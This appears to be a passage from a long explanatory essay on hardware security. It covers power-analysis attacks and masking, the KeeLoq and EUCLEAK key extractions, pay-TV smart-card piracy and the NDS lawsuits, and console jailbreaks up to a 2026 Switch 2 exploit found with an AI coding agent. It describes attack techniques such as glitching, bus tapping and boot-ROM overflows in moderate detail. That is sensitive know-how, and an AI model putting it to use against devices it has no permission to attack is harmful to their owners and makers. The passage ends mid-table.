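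Masking instead splits each secret bit *v* into two shares. Before using *v*, the chip picks a random bit *v*<sub>1</sub>, calculates *v*<sub>2</sub> = *v* ⊕ *v*<sub>1</sub>, and then works only with *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of *v*, so the attacker learns nothing about *v* from one share alone and has to combine noisy measurements of both. According to *New Instantiations of the CRYPTO 2017 Masking Schemes* (2018), experiments show that the attacker's work grows exponentially with the number of values they have to observe.

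In the simplest case, where each share leaks separately and equally, using *n* shares reduces the correlation from *ρ* to *ρ*<sup>*n*</sup>, so the attacker needs about 25/*ρ*<sup>2*n*</sup> traces. The next table applies this formula to the smart card above and to a version with a signal ten times weaker.

| Shares | Traces needed, original signal | Traces needed, signal ten times weaker |
|---|---|---|
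| 1 (no masking) | 450 | 45,000 |
| 2 | 8,200 | 82 million |
| 3 | 150,000 | 150 billion |

Masking does little for a chip that leaks strongly, but on a chip whose signal is already well hidden, each extra share multiplies the attacker's work by a large factor. Kocher and colleagues took over an hour to record 65,536 encryptions. At that speed, recording 82 million traces would take nearly two months, and recording 150 billion would take more than 250 years.

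Masking also makes the chip slower or larger. According to *Higher-order CIS codes* (2014), this overhead grows with the square of the masking order, a measure of how many shares an attacker has to combine, or with the cube if stray signals inside the circuit could mix the shares. Commercial products at the time used order two. Real chips can give less protection than their masking order suggests, because shares that meet inside the circuit may leak together. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) questioned an assumption behind many security proofs for masking, that an attacker can observe only a few points in the circuit at once. *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware* (Moradi, Mischke and Paar, 2011) found in measurements on an FPGA that masking, shuffling and added noise did increase the number of traces an attack needed.

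DPA also needs many operations with the same key, so a designer can change the key before the attacker has enough traces. Nagpal (2024), in lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, described a scheme that uses each key only twice, once to encrypt data and once to generate the next key. Kocher and colleagues had suggested hashing the key between uses, which destroys any partial information the attacker has gathered, and counting how often a device uses a key. Changing the key requires both sides of a connection to keep their keys synchronized. It also doesn't suit a long-term signing key, such as one for attestation, because other people rely on the matching public key staying the same.

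### Patents and certificates

Kocher's company, Cryptography Research, patented many of the countermeasures and licensed them to chip makers. Infineon, a large German manufacturer of security chips, bought a licence in August 2008. The companies' joint announcement (Infineon, 2008) noted that leading certification standards required protection against side channels. In 2011, the technology company Rambus agreed to buy Cryptography Research for $342.5 million (Mann, 2011, *Rambus acquires Cryptography Research*). A later Rambus announcement, *Agreement covers Differential Power Analysis countermeasures*, said that over five billion security products a year were made under licence. The countermeasures had clearly reached the mass market, although a licence does not prove that a manufacturer applied them well.

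Certification laboratories were responsible for checking smart-card makers' defences. Under Common Criteria, the main international scheme, an independent laboratory tries to break a product, and a national authority issues a certificate if the product passes. The scheme grades resistance to attack from 1 to 5, and makers of bank cards and identity documents usually want the top grade. The quality of these reviews was a concern from the beginning. Kocher and colleagues knew of several vulnerable products that had passed because reviewers analysed their data naively. They recommended that reviewers be able to switch off a chip's random delays, which could otherwise hide a leak during testing.

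Attackers also learned to get more from each trace. In a template attack, the attacker studies a spare device with a known key and records what the signal looks like for each possible value of the data, then compares the target's traces with these templates. In 1999, an automated version could already find DES keys on most smart cards with fewer than 15 traces. Neural networks can now learn the patterns automatically from the spare device's traces. They can also be trained to tolerate small shifts in timing, which makes random delays less useful as a defence.

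### KeeLoq

Many remote controls for cars and garage doors use KeeLoq, a cipher with a 64-bit key. A team at Ruhr University Bochum broke commercial KeeLoq products with power analysis in 2008, nine years after Kocher's paper. Paar, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2009), in *KeeLoq and Side-Channel Analysis*, wrote that the attack looked almost straightforward in hindsight but had taken about two years to develop. They spent a surprisingly long part of that time taking measurements and wondering why they weren't succeeding.

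Once the attack worked, ten traces and a few minutes were typically enough to clone a remote control. Slower measuring equipment also worked, but it required more traces. To find the key of one type of chip, the team needed about 10 traces at 200 million samples a second, 60 at 50 million and 1,250 at 10 million.

The receiver in the garage or car was a more valuable target because it held the manufacturer's key, a global secret that receivers used to work out the key of each new remote. The team's first attack on it took about 10,000 traces, because the receiver's software ran at an uneven speed, which made the traces hard to align. The team later found that the speed depended on the data, which let them extract the manufacturer's key from a single trace with simple power analysis.

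These products had no effective protection against side channels, so the KeeLoq case is little evidence of how well countermeasures work. It does show that a well-known attack can remain usable for years when manufacturers face no pressure to defend against it. In a conference talk, Eisenbarth and Kasper cautioned that their results did not mean criminals had used side channels against real systems.

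### EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to extract private keys from the electromagnetic radiation of a YubiKey 5, a small USB device that people use to log in to websites. The YubiKey 5 contains Infineon's SLE78 chip. Certification should have worked best for this kind of chip, because Infineon designed it for banking and identity cards and it held the top Common Criteria grade for resistance to attack.

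The YubiKey signs each login request with a scheme called ECDSA. For every signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number, or nonce, *k*. If *h* is the hash of the request, *d* the private key and *r* a published number that the chip calculates from *k*, the other published part of the signature is

*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *N* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange this to get *d* = *r*<sup>−1</sup>(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*.

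Infineon's software calculated *k*<sup>−1</sup> with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which performs a series of divisions whose timing depends on the number being inverted. Infineon had masked *k* by multiplying it by a random number, so the timing revealed only the masked value. But the random number was only 32 bits long, while *k* has up to 256 bits. After recovering the masked value, Roche could find the mask by trying all the possibilities, or in roughly 2<sup>16</sup> steps with a better method. Infineon eventually fixed this by making the mask as long as *k*.

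Roche's basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey he used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, although he was confident the cheaper one would have been enough. He learned how the software worked from a Feitian smart card, which had a similar chip but let him choose the keys. He then sorted the card's signals into 179 reference patterns that served as templates. The project took two years with long pauses, and he gave it up for several months in 2023 after his first version of the attack failed.

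The final attack was much quicker than the research. Roche recorded 200 signatures from the YubiKey in about five minutes. Six of them suited his method, and five of those revealed the key. He spent almost 24 hours matching patterns, mostly by hand, but estimated that automation would cut this to less than an hour. In 2021 his company, NinjaLab, had needed about ten hours with a Google Titan security key, which contained an older chip from another manufacturer, NXP.

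An attacker still has to open each YubiKey and make a separate recording for each secret key inside it. NinjaLab advised people to keep using affected devices because they protect against fake login pages, a far more common threat. But the flaw was in a library that Infineon used in four families of chips. Roche completed the attack on two products and found strong evidence that newer Infineon chips had the same weakness, including modules that help computers start securely. Some manufacturers write their own cryptographic software for Infineon chips, so not every product was affected. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) concluded that the German identity card was safe, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

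The fix reached only some of the devices. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own library in May 2024, but owners cannot update older YubiKeys. The BSI issued new certificates for three Infineon security modules with corrected software. As of March 2025, the conference slides *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025) listed corrected versions of the library for the newer chip families but none for the family that includes the SLE78.

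In late 2024 the security company NCC Group tried to repeat the work in two weeks. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the team made a probe from thin cable and a piece of copper tube and captured the signal Roche had found. They ran out of time before recovering a key. Publication had greatly shortened the search for the leak, but turning the signal into a key still took specialist work.

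### How far the industry succeeded

Smart-card makers stopped the cheap, general attack of 1999. Kocher's team could measure an unfamiliar product's power consumption with inexpensive equipment and find the key by statistical analysis. Against a certified chip, Roche needed equipment costing about 25 times as much and, more importantly, two years of intermittent expert work to find one mistake in one library. The RP2350's early resistance to power analysis also suggests that chips can be protected against such attacks, although attackers may have kept other successes secret.

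Most of the extra effort went into finding the flaw the first time. Someone who automated EUCLEAK could then extract each further key with a few minutes of recording and perhaps an hour of computing. Each extraction exposed only one key, unlike in the KeeLoq attack, but every device had the same flaw.

Certification was a weaker safeguard than the number of certificates suggests. Roche counted 77 certification reports for chips with the vulnerable library between 2010 and 2024, and about 80 evaluations in total. The leak was not especially well hidden. He first noticed it because an operation on a secret number took a different time in each signature, which designers of secure chips normally avoid. The evaluators, unlike Roche, could read the source code. But the reports amounted to far fewer than 77 independent tests, because they covered related versions of the same software and one laboratory,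 TÜViT, carried out all the evaluations. Makers of passports and bank cards then relied on the chip's certificate to get their own products certified. Outside researchers also found ROCA and Minerva, two other flaws in certified products.

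## How did pay-TV companies lose and then regain control of their cards?

Pay-TV cards were the first smart cards that many people had a reason to attack. Anderson pointed out in *Tamper Resistance* that someone who hacked a phone's SIM card could only charge calls to their own account, and industry executives told him that until about 1995 no customer would pay for serious security. Satellite television gave people a reason to attack cards because its signals cover whole continents. Broadcasters had usually bought film rights for only one or two countries and couldn't legally sell cards elsewhere, so forgers had no legal competition there. When British satellite channels began encrypting *Star Trek* in 1993, Germans who had watched it for years could no longer get it legally, and many engineering students started looking for flaws.

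### Conditional access

A pay-TV company broadcasts the same scrambled signal to everyone and uses a system called conditional access to control who can unscramble it. VideoCrypt, the system Sky used in Britain, cut each line of the picture at a secret point and swapped the two pieces. A line containing ABCDEFGH, cut after C, went out as DEFGHABC. To find the cuts, the decoder needed a secret number called a control word. As Kuhn, in *Attacks on Pay-TV*, explained, it got one in four steps:

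1. The broadcaster hid a 32-byte message in the gap between pictures.
2. The decoder passed the message to the viewer's smart card.
3. If the subscription was valid, the card used a secret algorithm to calculate a 60-bit control word from the message.
4. The decoder used that control word for 2.5 seconds, then needed a new one.

The messages could also switch individual cards on or off. But every card on a channel gave the same reply to the same message, so the algorithm was a global secret that a pirate had to extract only once.

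Viewers could also unscramble the picture without a card. Neighbouring lines of a picture look alike, so a computer could find where each line had been cut by sliding its pieces until they matched the next line. Kuhn showed a black-and-white picture recovered this way without the card's secret. Digital television encrypts the picture as data, which ruled out this attack and made the card the main target.

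### Sky's first cards

Some pay-TV companies sent out cards with every channel enabled, then cancelled the unpaid channels by satellite after an introductory period. In the earliest attacks, hackers put a small device between the card and the decoder to discard the cancellation messages, without tampering with the chip itself.

VideoCrypt included a test for counterfeit cards, but it was badly implemented. Each genuine card held a secret number *S* whose square, modulo a public number *N*, equalled the card's serial number *V*. To prove this without revealing *S*, the card picked a random number *R* and sent *X* = *R*<sup>2</sup> mod *N*. The decoder then requested either *R* or *RS*, and checked that the square of the reply equalled *X* or *XV*. A counterfeiter who didn't know *S* could prepare for one request but not both. The first decoders accepted cards that failed the test. They also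 did not store earlier values of *X*, so a counterfeit card could replay one recorded set of answers indefinitely.

Pirates had broken Sky's 07 card by 1994, when the company replaced it with the 09. They had broken the 09 by 1995. Pay-TV companies tried to make each card last longer by storing spare keys or algorithms in it. An attacker who probed the chip's internal wires could see only those in use, and when pirate cards appeared, the company activated a spare by satellite. This worked until Kömmerling found a way to step through a chip's entire memory, which exposed the spares. On the 09 card, Sky could also send commands that made the card run obscure parts of its program, which changed the result. A pirate who had rewritten the algorithm for a different processor would then get the wrong control word. Kuhn found that such commands stopped pirates for only a few days.

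Sky's next card, the 10, contained a second, custom-made chip, so that pirates would have to reconstruct a circuit rather than copy a program. According to Anderson, the first design of this type had a basic flaw. The custom chip always calculated the key and left the main processor to control its release, so hackers tapped the wire between the two. Kuhn's version of the attack on the 10 card replaced the main processor with an external one and kept Sky's custom chip to do the secret calculation. It needed a 1 mm drill, a sharp knife and conductive silver ink.

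### DirecTV and the pirate trade

The American company DirecTV launched its satellite service in 1994 with a card based on Sky's 09. NDS, a subsidiary of Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, designed the cards for both companies. The table shows how DirecTV's cards fared. The dates come from trade and news reports, and the times hackers took to break the cards are approximate.

| Card | First shipped | When pirates broke it | What DirecTV did next |
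|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1994 | By about 1997 | Introduced the H card |
| H | Late 1996 | Within months | Disabled pirate cards by satellite |
| HU | Early 1999 | Within about two years | Replaced all cards from 2002 |
| Fourth generation | 2002 | No break by 2008, according to NDS | |

Much of the pirate trade was in Canada, where selling forged cards was still legal. Wired's *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All* reported that groups of dealers there could raise about $50,000 to hire a programmer to reverse engineer the latest card. Pirate cards sold for about $200, so 250 sales would bring in that much. The price was higher in the United States, where the Department of Justice put it at $325 to $425 on the black market. Undercover customs agents sold 3,577 pirate cards before June 1999 for about $516,000. They averaged only $144 a card because they sold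 most of them to dealers.

Estimates of the profits from pirate cards vary by source. Christopher Tarnovsky, an American engineer who repaired pirate cards before NDS hired him, told Wired that Canadian dealers could make $400,000 in a weekend. Ron Ereiser, a dealer who had once employed him, called talk of millions in a month "an absolute crock". When Canadian authorities raided another dealer in 1998, they seized $5.5 million, though not all of it came from piracy.

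DirecTV first responded with electronic countermeasures, signals that disabled pirate cards but left genuine ones working. Dealers then faced angry customers until somebody found a fix. Ereiser offered Tarnovsky $20,000 to provide fixes, and Tarnovsky said he often needed only minutes. After NDS hired Tarnovsky, he kept his pirate identity and gave Ereiser a program that made H cards. It worked only with a device attached to Ereiser's computer and made a limited number of cards, all of which NDS could disable at any time.

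### Black Sunday

DirecTV's best-known countermeasure took effect on Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) reported that the company could reprogram both cards and receivers by satellite. In the 1990s it had sent out a program that looked for pirate code on H cards and damaged any card that had it. Pirates responded by making their cards read-only.

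More than a year before Black Sunday, DirecTV found a way round this. It sent a few bytes to every H card and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card that lacked them. Pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again. By November 2000 the company had made 63 of these updates, and pirates had realised that the bytes formed a program. They predicted that it would let DirecTV disable their cards on command. In January 2001 the company used the program to write an endless loop into a part of the cards' memory that nobody could rewrite.

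Tarnovsky, who says he created the countermeasure, remembered that it was sent in about five dozen pieces over two months. The Register reported a much longer period that week. Nobody published a reliable count of the cards destroyed. The Register reported thousands, Wired tens of thousands, and the Los Angeles Business Journal hundreds of thousands.

DirecTV called it the company's most successful effort so far, according to Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*, but piracy continued. Pirates who used a PC to imitate a card were unaffected, and hacked versions of the newer HU card were already on sale. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported that dozens of websites were soon selling ways to get around the damage. A DirecTV spokesman told the Los Angeles Business Journal that countermeasures were "a short-term solution".

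### The lawsuits against NDS

Pay-TV companies also attacked each other's cards. Kömmerling told the Australian Financial Review that he had been a consultant to NDS since mid-1996 and had helped it set up a research centre in Haifa, Israel (*Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers*, 2002). *Rupert Murdoch Firm Goes on Trial for Alleged Tech Sabotage* (Zetter, 2008) reports that NDS researchers there cracked the card of the company's main competitor, NagraStar, in late 1997, after about six months' work with an electron microscope. NDS didn't dispute extracting the code. It said any company would reverse engineer a rival's product to compete, and denied passing the results to pirates.

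The French broadcaster Canal+ sued first, in March 2002. According to Next TV's *Canal+ and NDS in Countersuits*, it alleged that NDS engineers had broken its card in 1998 and published the code on websites used by counterfeiters in 1999, causing more than $1 billion in damage. Kömmerling said in an affidavit that the engineers had used a method he taught them and that NDS had told Tarnovsky to post the code. NDS called the suit baseless. The case never reached trial because Canal+'s parent company made a deal with News Corporation that required Canal+ to drop it.

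EchoStar, which ran the American satellite service Dish Network, and NagraStar sued NDS in 2003. They alleged that Tarnovsky had written a program for making pirate NagraStar cards, and that NDS was responsible for an anonymous internet posting in December 2000 that explained how to hack them. Witnesses estimated that 100,000 to 165,000 pirate cards followed the posting. US authorities had intercepted two parcels addressed to Tarnovsky, with about $40,000 in cash hidden inside electronic equipment. Tarnovsky denied everything and suggested that someone on NagraStar's side had sent the money to frame him. According to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*, NDS argued that information about hacking EchoStar's system had been on the internet since 1996.

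In May 2008 the jury rejected the claim about the posting, which an appeal court later called the focus of the suit, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Special Fee-Shifting Statutes*. The jury did find that NDS had broken federal communications law and California's penal code. In the *Permanent Injunction* issued by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Judge David Carter tied these violations to one test in November 2000, in which Tarnovsky received EchoStar's signal without permission. Carter added that the security suppliers of both Dish Network and DirecTV appeared to have acted unlawfully to varying degrees, and that both sides had admitted running such tests.

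The jury put the actual damage at $45.69, the cost of one smart card, on each of two counts. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Final Judgment* (2012) awarded EchoStar $1,500 in statutory damages and a few hundred dollars more, and ordered it to pay NDS $17.9 million in legal fees. The case therefore established that a professional laboratory had extracted a competitor's code, but not that the laboratory's owner had leaked it. Six months was not exceptionally fast, since pirates had broken DirecTV's H card in about the same time.

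### Replacing the cards

Kuhn concluded from these contests that pirates would reverse engineer any security chip within weeks if they saw a chance to make a million dollars. He advised pay-TV companies to plan for recovery when they designed a system, and proposed a way to avoid replacing every card after a break. The company creates 300 keys in 10 groups of 30, and gives each card one key from each group. When pirates open a card, the company stops using that card's 10 keys and sends out new secrets encrypted under the others. A genuine card continues to work as long as at least one of its keys is still safe. If pirates open 20 cards, the share of genuine cards with no safe key left is

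(1 − (29/30)<sup>20</sup>)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.08%

A company with 10 million subscribers would have to replace about 8,400 cards. But by the same formula, if pirates opened 100 cards, the company would have to replace 71% of all its cards, so the scheme still depends on a chip that is expensive to open.

In practice, the companies replaced all their cards. In 2002 DirecTV began sending more than 15 million fourth-generation cards to its customers, a process it expected to take six months, according to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*. EchoStar replaced more than 9 million cards in 2003 at a stated cost of $93 million, or roughly $10 a card. The cost was low because the secrets were stored on a removable card. If they had been built permanently into the receiver, the companies would have had to replace the receivers too. The companies also had a live connection to every customer.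 DirecTV could force pirates to accept its updates because a viewer who blocked all messages from the satellite would get no new control words.

### Why later cards lasted

Replacing a card helps only until attackers break the new chip. DirecTV gained a few months by switching from the F card to the H card, and perhaps two years with the HU card.

Later chips were harder to copy. Designers moved the secret calculation from a separate chip into the main processor, so attackers no longer had a convenient wire to tap and had to reconstruct the circuit instead. A pirate card also needed a more expensive processor to imitate that circuit. Attackers could still trace circuits of a few thousand logic gates by hand from photographs, but larger ones required electron microscopes and special software. By the late 1990s some pirates were paying commercial laboratories to do this work. Manufacturers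 covered the chips with sensor meshes, and they scattered the circuits so that attackers could no longer recognise the important parts by eye. Pay-TV companies also had their chips customised.

One insider's account suggests that the improved chips still had flaws. In TheSixthAxis' *PS3 OtherOS* (2010), a hacker whom NDS had hired to improve Sky's cards put the cost of redesigning and distributing the next card at £21 million. He said that nobody ever publicly reverse engineered it, but that he had found several weaknesses himself, including a way to read part of its memory, and that NDS corrected them by satellite before anyone else exploited them. If he is right, the card lasted partly because NDS could repair it after release.

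NDS claimed in 2008, during and after the EchoStar trial, that its systems had "zero piracy". It had an obvious reason to praise its own products at the time, but the claim is consistent with the lack of any known pirate version of DirecTV's fourth card.

### Sharing control words

A card that nobody can copy still has to output control words, and a subscriber can pass them on. VideoCrypt's control words took up only 24 bits a second, so those for an hour-long programme would fit in about 11 kilobytes. Viewers without a card recorded the scrambled programme on an ordinary video recorder, downloaded a file of control words that a subscriber had published, and played the tape through a decoder while a PC imitated the card. Kuhn described this as common practice when sharing control words live was still only a proposal. Permanent internet connections later made live sharing practical.

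This attack needs no microscope and reveals none of the card's secrets, so a stronger chip doesn't prevent it. A company can encrypt the control word on its way from the card to the decoder, but then it has to protect a secret in the decoder as well. In restreaming, a subscriber sends out the unscrambled picture instead. This requires far more bandwidth than sharing control words, but it works however well the company protects its cards and decoders. Both methods depend on a paying subscriber and a continuing service, so the company has an account to find and close. Legitimate viewing has also moved from satellite to broadband, where subscriptions are easier to manage, as Anderson noted in *Copyright and DRM* (2020).

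### How much did better chips contribute?

By 2008 American satellite piracy was far below its peak of 1998 to 2001, according to Wired. It is hard to say how much better chips contributed to the fall, because DirecTV's fourth card and Canada's ban on selling forged cards both arrived in 2002, while the company was also suing its customers. DirecTV seized customer lists from sellers of card equipment, sent more than 170,000 demand letters and filed over 24,000 lawsuits, according to EFF's *Satellite TV Giant Will No Longer Prosecute Users for Mere Possession*. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that the company made little effort to separate pirates from people who used the equipment legally. Large dealers faced prison, but it took a long time to stop one who had been in the business since the 1980s. He had more than 100 sub-dealers, and was sentenced to seven years and ordered to pay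 $24 million, according to Widescreen Review.

Dish Network is a partial comparison, because it operated in the same country under the same laws. Pirates continued to defeat its encryption after the 2003 card swap, and they put the code online for use in receivers that imitated a Dish card. Prosecution had not put one importer of these receivers out of business, but Dish's introduction of a stronger system, Nagra 3, threatened to. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he planned to hire hackers to break Nagra 3 so that his products would still have a market.

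This suggests that better chips were necessary for the recovery, and that they took full effect only after the companies withdrew the old cards. Countermeasures mainly gave the companies time. Anderson gave more of the credit to legal action, especially where companies coordinated it with technical measures. The two reinforced each other because each countermeasure sent customers back to their pirate dealers for a repair, and dealers who had to advertise were easier to find and prosecute.

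## How long did game consoles hold out, and who broke them?

Pay-TV companies could post every customer a new card, but a console maker that finds a flaw in its chip can correct only the consoles it has yet to build, and has to rely on software updates for the rest. The table gives the first public break of the main consoles since the PlayStation 2, and the first cheap way to run copied games. Homebrew means programs that hobbyists write for a console without the manufacturer's approval. A modchip is a chip that an owner solders to the console's circuit board.

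| Console | Launch | First public break | First cheap way to run copied games | Point of entry | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | March 2000 | By May 2002 | Modchips, by 2002 | Disc check | Copied games |
| Xbox | November 2001 | Early 2002 | Modchips, 2002 | Key read from a bus | Linux, homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | May 2006 | Altered drive firmware, May 2006 | Disc drive | Copied games |
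| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | USB device, August 2010 | USB port | Sales, copied games |
| Wii | November 2006 | By December 2007 | Drive modchips, 2007 | Exposed memory connections | Linux, homebrew |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | By 2017 | Software, by 2018 | Web browser and kernel | Homebrew, research |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | None known | Boot ROM | Research |
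| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | Modchips and software, 2018 | Boot ROM | Homebrew |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | 2022 | Software, on most consoles by October 2026 | Disc player and kernel | Research, bounties, homebrew |
| Xbox Series X and S | November 2020 | None known | None known | – | – |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 | None known | An older game | Homebrew |

At least six of the eleven consoles were hacked within two years of launch, but the dates depend on what counts as a break. Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) lists the Wii as hacked after one month, although the group that hacked it explained its method at a conference 13 months after launch. The only public Xbox Series exploit listed in sergioprado.blog's *Breaking the console* dates from 2024. It reached the kernel of SystemOS, the operating system for menus and apps, but games run on a separate operating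 system.

### The first Xbox

Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on each Xbox and earned about $7 from each game that another company published, according to Huang. A customer had to buy about 20 games, or more than $1,000 worth, before Microsoft broke even. An owner who used the console only as a cheap Linux computer therefore cost the company money even without copying any games.

Huang, then at MIT, started with the console's flash memory chip. It contained plausible start-up code, but the code's decryption routine produced only noise. He overwrote the place in flash where the processor's first instruction should have been, and the console still started as usual, so the code was a decoy and the real boot ROM had to be inside another chip.

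Opening that chip would have required a specialist laboratory with an electron microscope. The memory bus had 128 data lines, and measuring them would have taken four adapters at about $600 each. The link between the console's two support chips was much easier to reach, with only ten signals running in straight lines across the board. Microsoft had labelled the clock lines. The boot ROM's contents crossed this link unencrypted on their way to the processor. Microsoft had relied on the link's speed to keep people out, and commercial equipment for reading it cost more than $25,000.

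Huang designed a small adapter board, sanded the coating off the tracks and soldered the adapter to them. He recorded the signals with a programmable chip left over from his thesis work. The recording contained data but no addresses, so he couldn't tell which bytes were the key. He had a computer try each run of 16 consecutive bytes until one decrypted the bootloader.

The project took Huang three weeks of spare time, including a five-day wait for the board. Each board cost about $50, not counting the recorder he already had. Felix Domke, another console hacker, later guessed that all the equipment cost less than $200. Domke also recalled that Huang destroyed only one console, by opening a chip out of curiosity.

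The key worked on every Xbox, and Microsoft could change it only by making new chips. A hacker called visor soon found an attack that needed no key. The boot ROM ran unencrypted set-up commands from the flash memory, and altering those commands could make it run unsigned code. Factory test points on the circuit board also gave access to every pin of the memory chip, which made it easy to install altered software on many consoles.

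Xbox owners eventually didn't need to open the console to hack it. Several games failed to check the length of saved-game files, so a doctored file could take control of the game. Because Xbox games ran with the same privileges as the kernel, the file could then take control of the whole console.

### The Xbox 360

On the Xbox 360, Microsoft put the boot ROM inside the processor, gave each console its own key and encrypted programs in memory. A hypervisor, a small program with more authority than the operating system, allowed only code signed by Microsoft to run. These changes prevented Huang's attack. But the DVD drive still checked whether a disc was an original, and the processor accepted the result.

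In May 2006, six months after the Xbox 360's launch, a hacker known as commodore4eva released altered firmware, or built-in software, that made one make of the console's disc drive report copied discs as genuine. Owners had to open the console and connect the drive to a PC, but they didn't have to solder anything. Copied games passed Microsoft's signature check because an exact copy includes the original's valid signature. The altered firmware didn't let owners run homebrew software, which has no valid signature.

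Microsoft responded with new drive firmware, a new disc format and bans from its online service. On some later drives, owners had to drill into a chip before they could alter the firmware.

Hackers took longer to break the processor's security. In February 2007 an anonymous hacker published a flaw in the hypervisor that Microsoft could fix with an update. Other hackers then used a debugging connection to restore the old, flawed software, and Microsoft blocked this method with another update.

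In 2011, two hackers called GliGli and Tiros published an attack called the reset glitch, which no update could fix. While the console checked the hash of the next program, the attackers slowed the processor's clock and sent a pulse down its reset line. The pulse was too short to restart the chip but could make it accept an altered program. A cheap add-on board repeated the attempt until it succeeded. Microsoft corrected the weakness only in later versions of the hardware.

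The reset glitch worked on a whole generation of consoles, but someone had to fit a board to each one. An easier method had already been available for five years to owners who only wanted to play copied games.

### The Switch

Nintendo built the original Switch around a standard Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1, whose boot ROM had a recovery mode that accepted commands over USB. In 2018 Kate Temkin and the hacking team ReSwitched disclosed that the recovery mode did not properly check the size of a request. An owner could enter it by using a piece of wire to connect two contacts on the rail that holds the right-hand controller, then send an oversized request from a PC over USB. The excess data overwrote the address of the code the processor would run next, so the processor ran the owner's program before checking any signature.

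Nintendo fixed the flaw in later consoles, but according to sergioprado.blog, every Switch with the original chip is permanently vulnerable. The flaw was also easy to find. The hacking group fail0verflow wrote in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that several people had discovered it independently. Some people could therefore hack a Switch before the date in the table. fail0verflow had hesitated to publish because it feared piracy, but it expected another homebrew team to release the flaw anyway, or a company selling piracy modchips to act first.

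### The PlayStation 5

Hackers have broken the PlayStation 5 one software version at a time. An early attack combined five flaws to run outside code through the console's Blu-ray player. Another, called Byepervisor, defeated the hypervisor, but only on firmware versions 1 and 2. Sony closed known flaws with updates, so anyone who wanted to use an exploit had to stop updating. PlayStation 4 owners who jailbreak a console (remove its software restrictions) also lose access to Sony's online service.

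On 31 December 2025, hackers published the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* explained that Sony cannot replace the keys in existing consoles because they are fixed in the processor. Like the root keys that fail0verflow reported in 2021, they could help researchers study the console's software, but they did not provide an immediate jailbreak, and the other layers of protection remained in place.

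The keys probably do not let anyone sign software either. TechSpot described them as the keys that verify the bootloader's signature, which requires only a public key, and neither outlet reported that Sony's private signing key had leaked. If the leak contained only decryption and verification keys, an owner can read Sony's bootloader but would need to find another flaw to replace it with an altered one.

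A much larger break followed nine months later, in early September 2026, when a hacker called Jordy said he had found two flaws in how the PS5 manages memory. He had reported them to HackerOne, which pays rewards for such discoveries, but it refused to pay because someone else had reported them first. He then announced that an exploit would follow, according to *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026).

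Connor (2026) reported in *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked* that a jailbreak called Relapse was available for PS5 firmware 7.00 to 13.60 by 1 October. It already ran the latest games, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026).

Sony closed the flaw with firmware version 14.10. On 20 October, *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) reported an apparent kernel exploit on that version too. The developer Gezine had shown it in a 12-second video but kept the method private. According to *PS5 Firmware 14.10 zeigt Debug Settings, was heißt das für GTA 6?* (SecurityDog, 2026), he suspected that copying games off the console would now also require an attack on the hypervisor. Sony has since released version 14.20.

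### The Switch 2

A minor exploit for the Switch 2 appeared on launch day. Racinowska's *Switch 2 has been hacked on day 1* called it a tiny crack rather than a full jailbreak. Notebookcheck's *Switch 2* reports that Gezine later found an exploit that worked on every firmware version but stayed inside the restricted area where apps run.

The researcher Sammy Hajhamid and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced the first real jailbreak of the Switch 2 in October 2026. Hajhamid (2026), in *jailbreaking the switch 2*, describes connecting Codex to the console so that the agent could see the screen and press buttons. When the console crashed, Codex restarted it with a motorised light-switch presser. Codex first attacked the web browser and gained partial control, but newer defences blocked the next steps.

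Hajhamid then turned to SmileBASIC 4, a programming tool for the original Switch that also runs on the Switch 2. Hackers had broken the original console's root of trust in 2018, so its games could be decrypted and studied, which helped Hajhamid attack the Switch 2 eight years later. Codex found an arithmetic mistake in SmileBASIC that gave access to memory outside the program's own data. A second flaw, in the console's file service, then gave wider control.

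The Switch 2 jailbreak took about two weeks. TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) credited Codex with most of the work, but Hajhamid wrote that the jailbreak took substantial effort and that the first goal he set for Codex had failed. Owners have to rerun the jailbreak after each restart. Parreno (2026) pointed out in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time* that it does not run copied games.

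SmileBASIC 4 soon disappeared from Nintendo's online shop in the United States and Europe. On 10 November, less than three weeks after Hajhamid announced the jailbreak, Nintendo apparently blocked it with firmware 23.5.0. A developer quoted in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) said that individual games still have flaws, but hackers can no longer use them to reach the rest of the system.

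### Does stronger security buy more time?

In 2007 Steil compiled a table of devices, their protection and how long each took to hack, and he updated it in 2010. The version below is sorted from the longest time to the shortest and leaves out the PlayStation 2, for which he gave no time.

| Device | Year | Main protection | Time to break | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
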